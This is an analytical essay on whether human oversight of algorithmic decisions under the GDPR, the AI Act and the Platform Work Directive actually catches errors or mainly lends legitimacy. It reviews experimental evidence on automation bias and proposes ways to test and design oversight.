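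Judges' use of risk scores varies too. Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that higher scores led to longer sentences, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the tool less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time and that several other studies found frequent overrides. It also cites research on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. A court that wanted to improve its decisions would need to know which judges these were, and an average over all judges would hide them.

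### Why correction fails

A reviewer who fails to correct an error may lack the evidence, the time or a reason to look for it, or she may misjudge how much to trust the machine. These different problems can produce the same override rate.

The evidence is clearest for **missing information**. The hotline workers heard what the caller said and could open the family's records. A worker who saw a history of earlier investigations could suspect that a low score had left it out. The radiologists did better when they had contextual information. Among the 62 judges, those who beat the algorithm appear to have been better at picking out relevant signals from information it didn't use. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the professionals had only the characteristics the AI used for its grades, and they lost money by departing from those grades. A loan officer who sees only the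 score and the data behind it is in the same position. She might catch a data-entry mistake but has little basis for a better prediction.

However, more information doesn't help everyone. The researchers who studied the 62 judges trained a model on the additional information. The model became better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm and worse at predicting those of the others, which suggests that the others did not use the information consistently.

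Overseers also often lack feedback. Thirteen of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops after the experiment. They complained that at work they received no feedback on how their decisions or the AI's turned out, and asked for guidance on when to override. In lending, part of this gap is unavoidable, because a bank can see whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A loan officer may therefore wrongly confirm refusals for years without any sign of the mistake.

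Evidence on **workload** is less direct, because few of the experiments described here varied how much time people had. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on decision aids. *Check the box!* found that the quality of people's hiring decisions depended on how intensively they verified an AI's suggestions. Thorough verification takes time, so a high workload should make it less common.

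AI can also reduce the time people choose to spend on a decision. In the knee-scan experiment, the clinicians had no time limit, yet those outside sports medicine spent 8.9 seconds on each scan with the AI and 16.1 seconds without it. Their accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5% with the AI, so the faster reading was efficient overall. Faster reading becomes dangerous if a hospital treats the new speed as normal and then switches to a system that makes more errors, or if an update makes the existing system worse without anyone noticing.

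**Incentives** can encourage or discourage overrides. In the interviews, the bank and personnel staff saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. Such people are unlikely to correct discrimination that their employer appears to accept. At the Allegheny hotline, needing a supervisor's approval to override a high score gave workers a reason to follow it, but did not stop them from overriding wrong ones. Holding staff accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but it is unlikely to help if they have to account only for their overrides.

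Financial rewards alone did not produce good judgement either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not follow the AI, even though they would mostly have earned more by doing so. Rewarding correct decisions can't work if people have no way of knowing which decisions are correct.

**Misplaced trust**, the cause that Article 14 names, takes two forms. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, follows the usual practice of dividing automation bias into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. The misled knee-scan readers made commission errors. A loan officer who reviews only the refusals will never see the omission errors among the approvals.

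The other form is too little trust. The radiologists gave good predictions too little weight, and the bank and personnel staff departed from AI outputs that would have earned them more. Too much trust lowers the share of wrong outputs caught, while too little raises the share of right outputs reversed. When a system is right 95% of the time, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so slightly too little trust can do more harm than far too much. Article 14 requires providers to make overseers aware of the risk of trusting the system too much, but not of trusting it too little.

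Oversight would work worst if people intervened at the wrong moments. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Someone who reversed a larger share of right outputs than of wrong ones would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than half the time.

### Which findings apply to the decisions these laws cover?

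Whether people tend to trust a machine too much or too little may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed in 2020 that most research on automation bias concerned diagnosis in settings such as cockpits and hospitals, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerned predictions of how people will behave, where anyone will sometimes be wrong. Credit scoring and hiring involve predictions of this kind, while matching a face or reading a scan is diagnosis.

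Later findings only partly fit this pattern. The Joint Research Centre found the expected aversion in hiring and lending, but the radiologists also relied too little on AI for a diagnostic task. A bank can't assume from the type of task that its loan officers will distrust the score, especially if its procedures reward them for agreeing with it.

For lending and hiring in the EU, the Joint Research Centre's experiment is the most relevant because its participants do this kind of work and it tested discrimination directly. Its finding that individual overseers fail to filter out a biased system's influence should apply to real shortlisting, where the bias is usually less visible and nobody announces it in advance. The low rate of following the AI is less likely to apply, because an employee who has used a scoring program every day for three years, with targets to meet, works under different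 conditions from someone making 12 choices in an online experiment.

The hotline study is a better guide to public services where staff speak to people or can see their full records. Its result would not transfer to a benefits office that shows officials a risk category and little else. The admissions experiment covers a use that the AI Act also lists as high-risk, but it shows only that experienced staff with complete files and no cut-off score are not necessarily swayed by a number on the screen. For medical devices, the knee-scan results show that careful doctors can improve even a fairly accurate system, and the experiment with AI explanations shows that other doctors may not.

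Human intervention under Article 22(3) is harder to assess, because none of these studies tested it. Their participants looked at a case that the machine had processed but did not hear from the person concerned. The applicant's objection and any new evidence, such as a bank statement that proves a payment arrived on time, should make a reviewer's overrides more accurate than those in the experiments. But the interviewed professionals' loyalty to their employers suggests that a reviewer may be reluctant to overturn her own organisation's decision. An experiment could measure the net effect by planting known errors in a set of refusals and giving only some reviewers the applicant's objection.

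## Do these requirements lend legitimacy to flawed decisions?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight requirements can lend legitimacy to flawed programs. For example, a benefits office might buy a faulty program because its caseworkers will check the results, and claimants might accept a wrong refusal for the same reason. If the caseworkers rarely catch the errors, the requirement has mainly helped to bring the program into use.

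Green examined 41 policies on algorithms in government and sorted them by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Article 14 of the AI Act is closest to these seven because it requires oversight to be effective.

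### From weak oversight to false security

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments let algorithms influence important decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. This condition protects the public only if people can reliably notice and correct the algorithms' mistakes.
3. In general, people can't do this reliably.
4. Officials, companies and courts still treat a person's presence as a reason to accept an algorithm, and they blame that person when it fails.

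Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security, justify the use of faulty systems and shift accountability away from the people who chose those systems.

Experiments can test the premise about people's abilities, but Green uses cases to support the last premise, which concerns how institutions behave. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges continue to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on the fact that judges could decide how much weight to give the score. Austria's public employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, and told critics that its counsellors would make the final decisions. In Detroit, a false facial recognition match led police to arrest an innocent man, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective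 work.

In each case, someone cited human involvement to defend a system or to explain its failure. The cases don't show that this defence was decisive. The Wisconsin court might have accepted COMPAS on other grounds, and the Detroit detectives may really have done poor work.

Green adds that even effective oversight would lend legitimacy to an unjust system. If a government uses a program to carry out a policy that treats people unfairly, an official who corrects the program's mistakes only helps apply that policy more accurately. This objection doesn't depend on how well people oversee the program, so better training or interfaces wouldn't resolve it.

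### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague talk of human oversight to greenwashing. An organisation humanwashes a system when it mentions a human mainly to make the system look as good as possible, without disclosing its downsides. The paper mainly criticises the phrase "human in the loop".

The phrase "in the loop" fits a remotely controlled machine. Sensors send information to an operator, the operator sends instructions back, and the machine's next movement produces new information. A lending decision has no such loop, because information comes in from many sources and a result goes out. In everyday English, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed. A bank can therefore use the phrase for a clerk who merely receives the score, while its customers imagine someone in control. Wilson and colleagues accept the metaphor for systems that learn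 from people's feedback, but point out that this kind of loop trains a system and isn't meant to oversee it.

They also see a legal incentive to use the phrase. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive, for example, had an exclusion for human assessments that would have rewarded companies for claiming that a human was involved. They make a similar point about the GDPR but overstate it by writing that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. Only the right to information about a decision's logic is limited in this way.

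The paper analyses language and doesn't measure how often organisations mislead people in this way. Its authors plan to survey and observe the people whom organisations describe as in the loop. Meanwhile, they suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. A bank could answer with results from a test of whether its loan officers find planted errors. A bank that can offer only a job title may be humanwashing.

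### A second-class right

A legal right can also reassure people without protecting them. Lazcoz and de Hert wrote in 2022 that Article 22 had become an "unenforceable second-class right", like its predecessor in the 1995 directive, with broad exceptions and few court cases. Yet a company can tell customers that the law entitles them to human intervention.

"Unenforceable" was too strong even before the SCHUFA judgment and the Dutch authority's fine against Uber. Lazcoz and de Hert themselves mention that Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it hadn't given its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3).

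The right still seems hard to enforce, especially where an organisation has added a human reviewer in name only. The Dutch fine concerned decisions made without any human intervention, and the three drivers who disputed Uber's account of its reviewers won only on appeal. A loan applicant with a few hundred euros at stake is unlikely to go that far. So Article 22 is weakest against the kind of human involvement that Green, and Wilson and colleagues, criticise.

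### Do organisations adopt worse systems because a human will check them?

The criticism combines three claims: that oversight doesn't work, that its presence makes organisations more likely to adopt bad systems, and that it makes the public accept those systems. Each claim needs its own evidence. Overseers might perform badly without leading any organisation to adopt a bad system, and the public might trust a human check that works well.

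The evidence on how well people oversee these systems is mixed. Hotline workers and some doctors corrected many errors, while other professionals made decisions worse or let a biased system influence them. Green's premise is a sound warning against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't hold for every task.

*Human oversight of AI*, an overview in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. The evidence on adoption is weaker than it may seem, because the research mostly measures how comfortable members of the public, or people whom a decision would affect, say they feel. A hospital director who has to choose a diagnostic system may think differently, although she may find it easier to introduce one that patients accept.

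Human review appeals to politicians. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's framework to state bills. But lawmakers who require it might have permitted the AI systems without it.

EU law itself links human involvement to adoption more directly. The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a lender can use a scoring program that it might otherwise have no legal ground to use. Similarly, the AI Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Nominal human involvement doesn't satisfy either law, but an organisation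 that expects little enforcement may still treat it as sufficient.

To test the claim properly, researchers could describe the same faulty system to two groups of procurement officials and tell only one group that staff would review the system's results. If that group bought the system more often, and still did so after learning that the staff missed most errors, the promise of oversight would be lending legitimacy to a flawed system, as Green fears. None of the studies described here did this.

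### Do people accept decisions because a human was involved?

The claim about public acceptance has better support. In Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), 294 Americans each read 30 short descriptions of public decisions made by a computer program, ranging from which potholes to repair to which prisoners to release early. Each description included an error rate between 10% and 50%. Respondents rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate from −100 to 100. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

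| What the description included | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| A program, with a professional hired to oversee the decision | 8.94 |
| A program, with notice to citizens that it decides | −3.86 |
| A program, with neither | −26.39 |
| Human decision-makers | −8.72 |

One sentence about a professional overseer was thus enough to make the average rating positive. With other factors held constant, it raised perceived legitimacy by about 11 points compared with notice alone, about as much as a ten-point drop in the error rate, such as from 30% to 20%. The effect was larger for important decisions, although Waldman and Martin had expected it to be smaller. Mentioning the overseer added 19 points for parole and had no significant effect for potholes.

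The respondents read the error rate before they read about the professional, so some may have reasonably assumed that this person would correct the errors. The experiment didn't include an overseer known to be ineffective, and its paid online sample didn't represent the American population. It still shows that people may give credit for oversight without any information about its quality.

People do notice differences in how much a human contributes to a decision if they are told about them. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) described to participants four ways of making decisions on policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Participants considered a procedure fairest when the machine only gave an official additional information, and least fair when the machine decided alone. They considered a procedure in which an official usually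 followed the machine about as fair as one in which a human decided alone. Even limited human involvement therefore seemed fairer to them than full automation, although they had been told it was limited.

The decision-maker's profile can also affect how fair a decision seems. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study based on 21 interviews and a survey of 223 people, tested whether the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the origin of the data changed people's view of the decision-maker. Only the profile had an effect, and it influenced perceived fairness through the person's apparent ability and integrity. A bank might therefore make its refusals seem fairer by having a "senior credit specialist" sign them, even if she has no more time per file than a junior clerk.

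Other results are less favourable to human oversight. A study summarised in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. One study in the systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though still less fair than purely human ones.

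In China, human involvement had the opposite effect. *Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, asked people about quarantine decisions under the country's COVID-19 Health Code in situations where they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call a decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if a program had decided alone. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration were especially likely to regard full automation as more legitimate, which suggests they expected officials to discriminate against them. The finding comes from an authoritarian state and may not transfer to the EU. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a related American experiment, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested the local force had too few Black officers.

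Involving a human therefore doesn't make every system acceptable to everyone. But people who trust officials or professionals trust decisions more when they see signs of human involvement, even if those signs reveal little about the quality of that involvement. This supports the concern that the requirements may lend legitimacy to flawed decisions.

### Effective oversight among other safeguards

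Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. A high-risk system must also meet requirements on risk management, training data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company can't lawfully sell a scoring program built on unsuitable data and count on loan officers to find the resulting mistakes. The Act also bans certain uses, including some forms of social scoring, however well people oversee them.

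This answers much of the criticism as it applies to the text of the law. Green's argument is strongest where human discretion is the main safeguard, as in the Wisconsin court's treatment of COMPAS. Legal responsibility is also harder to shift onto an overseer in the EU, because both laws impose their duties and fines on organisations. The overseer may still become a moral crumple zone, blamed by the public or her employer.

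The reply is less convincing about practice. Article 14 sets no minimum for the errors overseers must catch, and nobody has to publish how many they catch. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier found that even the specific provision on automation bias would be difficult to enforce. A bank could truthfully tell applicants that EU law demands effective oversight without knowing whether its own oversight is effective. The demanding wording may then reassure people more than a modest requirement would.

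The other safeguards also don't fully answer the objection about unjust systems. The Act's bans cover only the uses that legislators agreed to prohibit. If a government lawfully uses an accurate program to enforce harsh benefit rules, the safeguards mainly ensure that it enforces them correctly.

### Dignity and the individual case

Human review may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce the number of errors. A credit score treats an applicant like other people with similar data. She may have missed two payments because she was in hospital and had a steady income ever since. A person can consider that explanation even if the model has no field for it, and can tell her why it does or doesn't change the result. Reviewers will sometimes be too generous, so their decisions may be no more accurate on average, but they still give her an answer to her own case. Courts hear defendants before sentencing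 them for a similar reason, and few people would give up the hearing if a formula predicted reoffending slightly better.

Many people experience assessment by a machine as a loss. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans similarly at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating work, partly because they found being evaluated by one dehumanising. In-Mind adds that people expect humans to be better at considering individual circumstances and think they have a better chance of persuading a human to change a decision. It criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk reduction, where the evidence for oversight is limited, and neglecting benefits such as the ability to contest decisions.

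This defence works best for Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets the applicant express her view and contest the refusal. The defence doesn't depend on people outperforming an algorithm, so evidence that they can't doesn't refute it. It also fits the finding that contestability makes a procedure seem fairer even where oversight does not. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) likewise found that people considered government algorithms more acceptable when they came with explanations, notice, a hearing and human involvement.

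The argument from dignity offers much less support for Article 14. An overseer who watches a dashboard may protect thousands of applicants from a fault, but she doesn't hear any of them. The argument justifies a real hearing, but it also implies that a sham one is worse than useless. An organisation that invites people to explain themselves to an employee who can't change the result wastes their time and misleads them about their chances.

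Not everyone will feel respected by a human reviewer. Someone who expects a person to be prejudiced may prefer a consistent machine. Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows for this preference because people have to request the review, whereas a rule that a human must make every decision would override it.

### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers often lack competence or have bad incentives, but draws a different conclusion from Green's evidence about people's abilities. Democracies keep public offices even though officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and guard against these failings by limiting terms of office, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this a paradox of democracy, because people have good reason to trust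 institutions that assume officials may fail. Laux wants to treat overseers likewise, so that the public's trust in them is "well-placed" and not naive.

Laux derives six principles, mainly for public institutions. EU law already reflects some of them:

| Principle | What it could mean for a benefits office | Related EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | It tests whether its overseers catch errors | The AI Act requires competence and training, but no such test |
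| Periodical mandates | It regularly changes its outside auditors | Articles 14 and 26 require no rotation |
| Collective decisions | Several people confirm sensitive results | The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Limited competence of institutions | A separate body checks the overseers | Market surveillance authorities can investigate |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal or sue | The GDPR gives rights to compensation and, for some automated decisions, human review; the AI Act allows complaints |
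| Transparency | It publishes how its overseers perform | The AI Act gives some rights to notice and explanation, but requires no such figures |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who changes clients often is less likely to go easy on one to keep its business, but has less time to learn how a complicated system works. Groups can correct an individual's mistakes or amplify them. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements, and would add a third if the two-person rule for biometric matches is meant to improve competence. Laux expects the principles to help more reliably against bad incentives than against a lack of competence.

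This is a good answer to anyone who would give up on oversight because overseers are fallible. It also explains how a human's presence could become real evidence of safety. If an office had to publish that its overseers caught 15% of planted errors, it could no longer use them so easily to reassure people, whereas a rate of 85% would justify some trust.

It is less successful as a defence of the current rules. The table's largest gaps concern testing and publication, the measures that would separate effective oversight from humanwashing. Extra layers of oversight can also become a formality, as when an auditor checks only whether an overseer signed every file. Some failures are hard to measure. Laux points out that people can agree on avoiding deaths as a benchmark but often disagree about what a fair decision is.

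### Oversight compared with what?

If the EU repealed these duties without replacing them, many people would lose protection. Banks could reject applicants automatically without offering them a review, and providers could sell high-risk systems that nobody can override. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, rather than simply remove human oversight.

Green and the defenders of oversight disagree partly because they compare it with different alternatives. Suppose a benefits office's caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 people a year. A new program would wrongly refuse 500 on its own, or 450 with overseers. If the office would introduce the program anyway, a duty to oversee it prevents 50 wrong refusals a year. If the office introduces the program only because oversight is promised, the duty leads to 150 more wrong refusals a year than the old procedure.

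With these figures, the duty does more good than harm only if there is less than a 25% chance that the office would adopt the program only because oversight is promised. If better overseers reduced the wrong refusals to 350, the duty would be worthwhile as long as that chance stayed below 75%. If they reduced wrong refusals below 300, adopting the program would no longer increase errors.

The risk that oversight requirements lend legitimacy to flawed decisions probably differs between organisations. A private bank that saves millions by automating its refusals is likely to automate them whether or not it must provide oversight, so the requirement mostly protects its applicants. A benefits office may need the approval of a minister, a parliament or a sceptical public before it can automate, and a promise that caseworkers will check every result could determine whether it gets that approval.

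## What would give overseers the ability as well as the authority?

A loan officer can correct a wrong refusal only if she can change it, knows enough to see that it is wrong, can keep her mind on the work and wants to get it right. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets all four. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, adopts the conditions in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and adds cases in which they were missing.

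Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff who oversee a program that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report faults to the provider. Overseers who can only object lack causal power if nobody considers their objections. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

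Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The loan officer has to see the payment history, but she doesn't have to understand every detail of the scoring program. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which people can lose through exhaustion or boredom. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight of a fleet of driverless cars ineffective if watching them is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

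An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions, though he may meet the other three conditions. Employers can also distort their staff's intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many didn't check them properly, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy.

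On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for their actions. An officer who had no way of knowing that a refusal was wrong therefore could not oversee the decision effectively or fairly be blamed for it. People seem to judge themselves in a similar way. When Faas and colleagues had participants oversee a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

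Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the AI Act but not with the GDPR. Neither law covers all four:

| Condition | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Secured, on the regulators' reading | Secured by Articles 14 and 26 |
| Epistemic access | Encouraged by the regulators' guidelines | Mostly secured, but Article 14 doesn't mention the system's input |
| Self-control | Left to some national guidance | Encouraged through "necessary support" and awareness of automation bias |
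| Fitting intentions | Left to some national guidance | Omitted, apart from the general pressure of fines |

The missing reference to input matters in the loan example because the officer may interpret the score correctly and still not notice that the bank booked two payments to the wrong account. Sterz and colleagues also read the powers to override and stop a system as covering self-control. That seems generous, because being able to stop a system doesn't keep an overseer attentive.

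### Measuring what overseers catch

Whether overrides help depends on how many wrong outputs people catch and how many correct ones they reverse. A deployer could measure both before introducing a system by giving its own staff the system's outputs for past cases with known answers. The EDPS calls for rigorous evaluation before deployment and warns that organisations may neglect it because they expect people to catch any errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

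The best argument for joint testing is that results vary so much between settings. A hospital can't infer from another hospital's figures how its own doctors will respond to wrong advice. But testing an accurate system takes many cases. Suppose a bank's program is wrong 2% of the time and its officers catch 30% of the errors. To avoid adding errors overall, they can reverse at most about 0.6% of the right outputs. If they reversed five of 1,000 right outputs in a test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, so the bank still wouldn't know whether their overrides reduce errors overall. At four minutes per file, reviewing those 1,000 outputs would take about 67 hours. The bank also never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can test whether officers spot a misrecorded payment more easily than whether they spot a poor prediction.

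Deployers can also measure how well overseers catch errors during normal work. Threat Image Projection, used in X-ray security screening, inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns immediately whether she found or missed them. A bank could do the same with invented loan files. If one file in 50 contained a planted error, an officer who handles 120 files a day would see about 50 planted errors a month, enough to distinguish someone who catches most errors from someone who catches few. She wouldn't know which files were tests, so the result would reflect her ordinary performance better than an announced exercise would.

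The EDPS recommends this technique for keeping people attentive but gives no figures on how much it improves detection, though it cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias. The bank has to make the planted files realistic and keep them out of its real lending decisions. Planted files also measure detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A slight preference for men, like the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, would not be visible in any single file.

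The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the guidance into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It recommends planting anomalies, provided they harm neither individuals nor the overseers' performance. It also recommends recording and analysing all overrides and reporting detection rates to management.

Override records are easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could reflect justified trust or habit. A bank can see from its records which loans went bad after an officer approved them against the program's advice, but not which refusals she wrongly confirmed. An officer whose record contains only her failed overrides has a good reason to stop overriding. Sterz and colleagues warn that people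 who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they think they can't explain well why they would override it.

A fairer record would include refusals that the officer confirmed. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for instance 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. For an officer with 120 files a day, that means 12 files, which would take a second person three hours at 15 minutes each. Sampling also comes too late for some people and misses others, so the EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

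### More time, and a first judgement without the score

Limiting caseloads is the simplest way to improve self-control and epistemic access. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. If a bank gave its officers 15 minutes per file instead of four, each would handle 32 files a day instead of 120, and the bank would need almost four times as many officers.

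The evidence that time pressure harms oversight is reasonably good, but it doesn't establish how many files a reviewer can safely handle. According to a 2017 paper on aviation and other fields, cited by the EDPS, automation bias can get worse when time is short. The EDPS also lists excessive workloads among the reasons Polish employment advisers rarely changed the computer's profiles. In some offices, however, managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so more time would not have helped the advisers there.

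Another approach is to send people fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The system decides when the set has only one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the proposed set. A bank could use this method to reserve its officers' time for uncertain applications, but every refusal the system made alone would come under Article 22.

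Reviewers who see a score first tend to notice evidence that agrees with it. Hiding the score until they have recorded their own judgement is meant to prevent this. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think about a case themselves reduced their reliance on the AI, although they liked the system less. The EDPS points out that some radiology departments already encourage doctors to make a judgement before they see the AI's.

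This procedure also makes automation bias easier to detect. If an officer approves an application, then sees the score and refuses it, the log records the change. In a planted case with a known answer, it also shows whether the change was a mistake. But officers have to assess every file from scratch, so the bank loses much of the time the program was supposed to save. Where the program is more accurate than the officers, they may also cling to their first view and reverse more of its correct results. Hiding the score at first therefore works better for people who trust a system too much than for people who trust it too little, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

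### Interfaces for overseeing instead of redoing the work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired.

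On reflection, participants preferred to check selected answers. Some would look at extreme scores, such as zero or full points, because they expected the AI to make more mistakes there. Others would look for students who had failed because of a grading error. One participant with this goal had a more positive experience than the rest. But participants also suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade, which shows the risk of letting overseers choose freely.

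They then designed interfaces on paper. All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers, and three wanted the AI to show its confidence or accuracy. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it would tempt people to regrade everything. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. One group added a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers, though Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI may increase bias.

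These designs mainly address self-control and fitting intentions, which the two laws largely neglect. The evidence for the designs is thin, since nobody tested whether they help people find more errors. Leaving out the accept button makes sense for someone who supervises a process under Article 14 of the AI Act. But if a bank used the same design for loan refusals, nobody would have considered most of the refusals individually, so they would count as solely automated under the GDPR.

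### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to requiring human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it got approval.

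In the earlier example, a benefits office's caseworkers wrongly refused 300 people a year, and a new program with overseers would wrongly refuse 450. Article 14 would let the office introduce the program and cite its overseers as a safeguard, whereas Green's proposal would require it to test the overseers first and disclose the likely increase in errors. That requirement addresses the worry that a promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable, because the office would need evidence that the oversight works.

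It is less clear who should judge the evidence. A parliament or city council has the democratic authority to decide whether a benefits program is fair, but few of its members can judge whether a test is sound. An agency that runs its own test can get flattering results by picking its best caseworkers and the errors that are easiest to catch. A data protection or market surveillance authority could examine the test more competently, but it has no mandate to decide how strict benefit rules should be. An independent body could check the test, and elected representatives could then decide whether the result is good enough.

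Approval would also need renewing. The EDPS checklist recommends reassessing oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make the overseers' training obsolete. Demanding proof in advance also favours the existing procedure, which stays in use while the proof is gathered. If caseworkers wrongly refused 600 people a year and the new program would wrongly refuse 450, each year of delay would mean 150 more wrong refusals.

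Green designed the proposal for governments, and only part of it suits private deployers. A bank doesn't answer to voters, and a public vote on every scoring program would be hard to justify. Unlike benefits claimants, a bank's customers can go elsewhere, although switching helps less if all lenders buy scores from the same agency. The duty to provide evidence could more easily apply to a bank. Article 27 of the AI Act already requires it to describe its oversight in an impact assessment and notify the authority of the results, so legislators could add a requirement to report detection rates. A small employer with a hiring tool could hardly test 1,000 files. The provider could run a trial with typical recruiters instead, but the results might not hold for an employer whose recruiters have half as much time.

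### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has a stricter law for platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that take or "support" decisions about platform workers, including the self-employed. A platform therefore can't avoid the directive's oversight rules by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendations.

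Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. Software may still flag a driver for suspected fraud, but it may not suspend the account before a human reviews the case. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers later had their names cleared.

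Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough overseers and give them the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. This protection directly addresses fitting intentions, because overseers who risk their jobs by overriding the software have a strong motive not to. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act has an equivalent protection. The EDPS checklist similarly recommends that overseers be able to stop a whole system without fear of reprisal, but this recommendation isn't binding.

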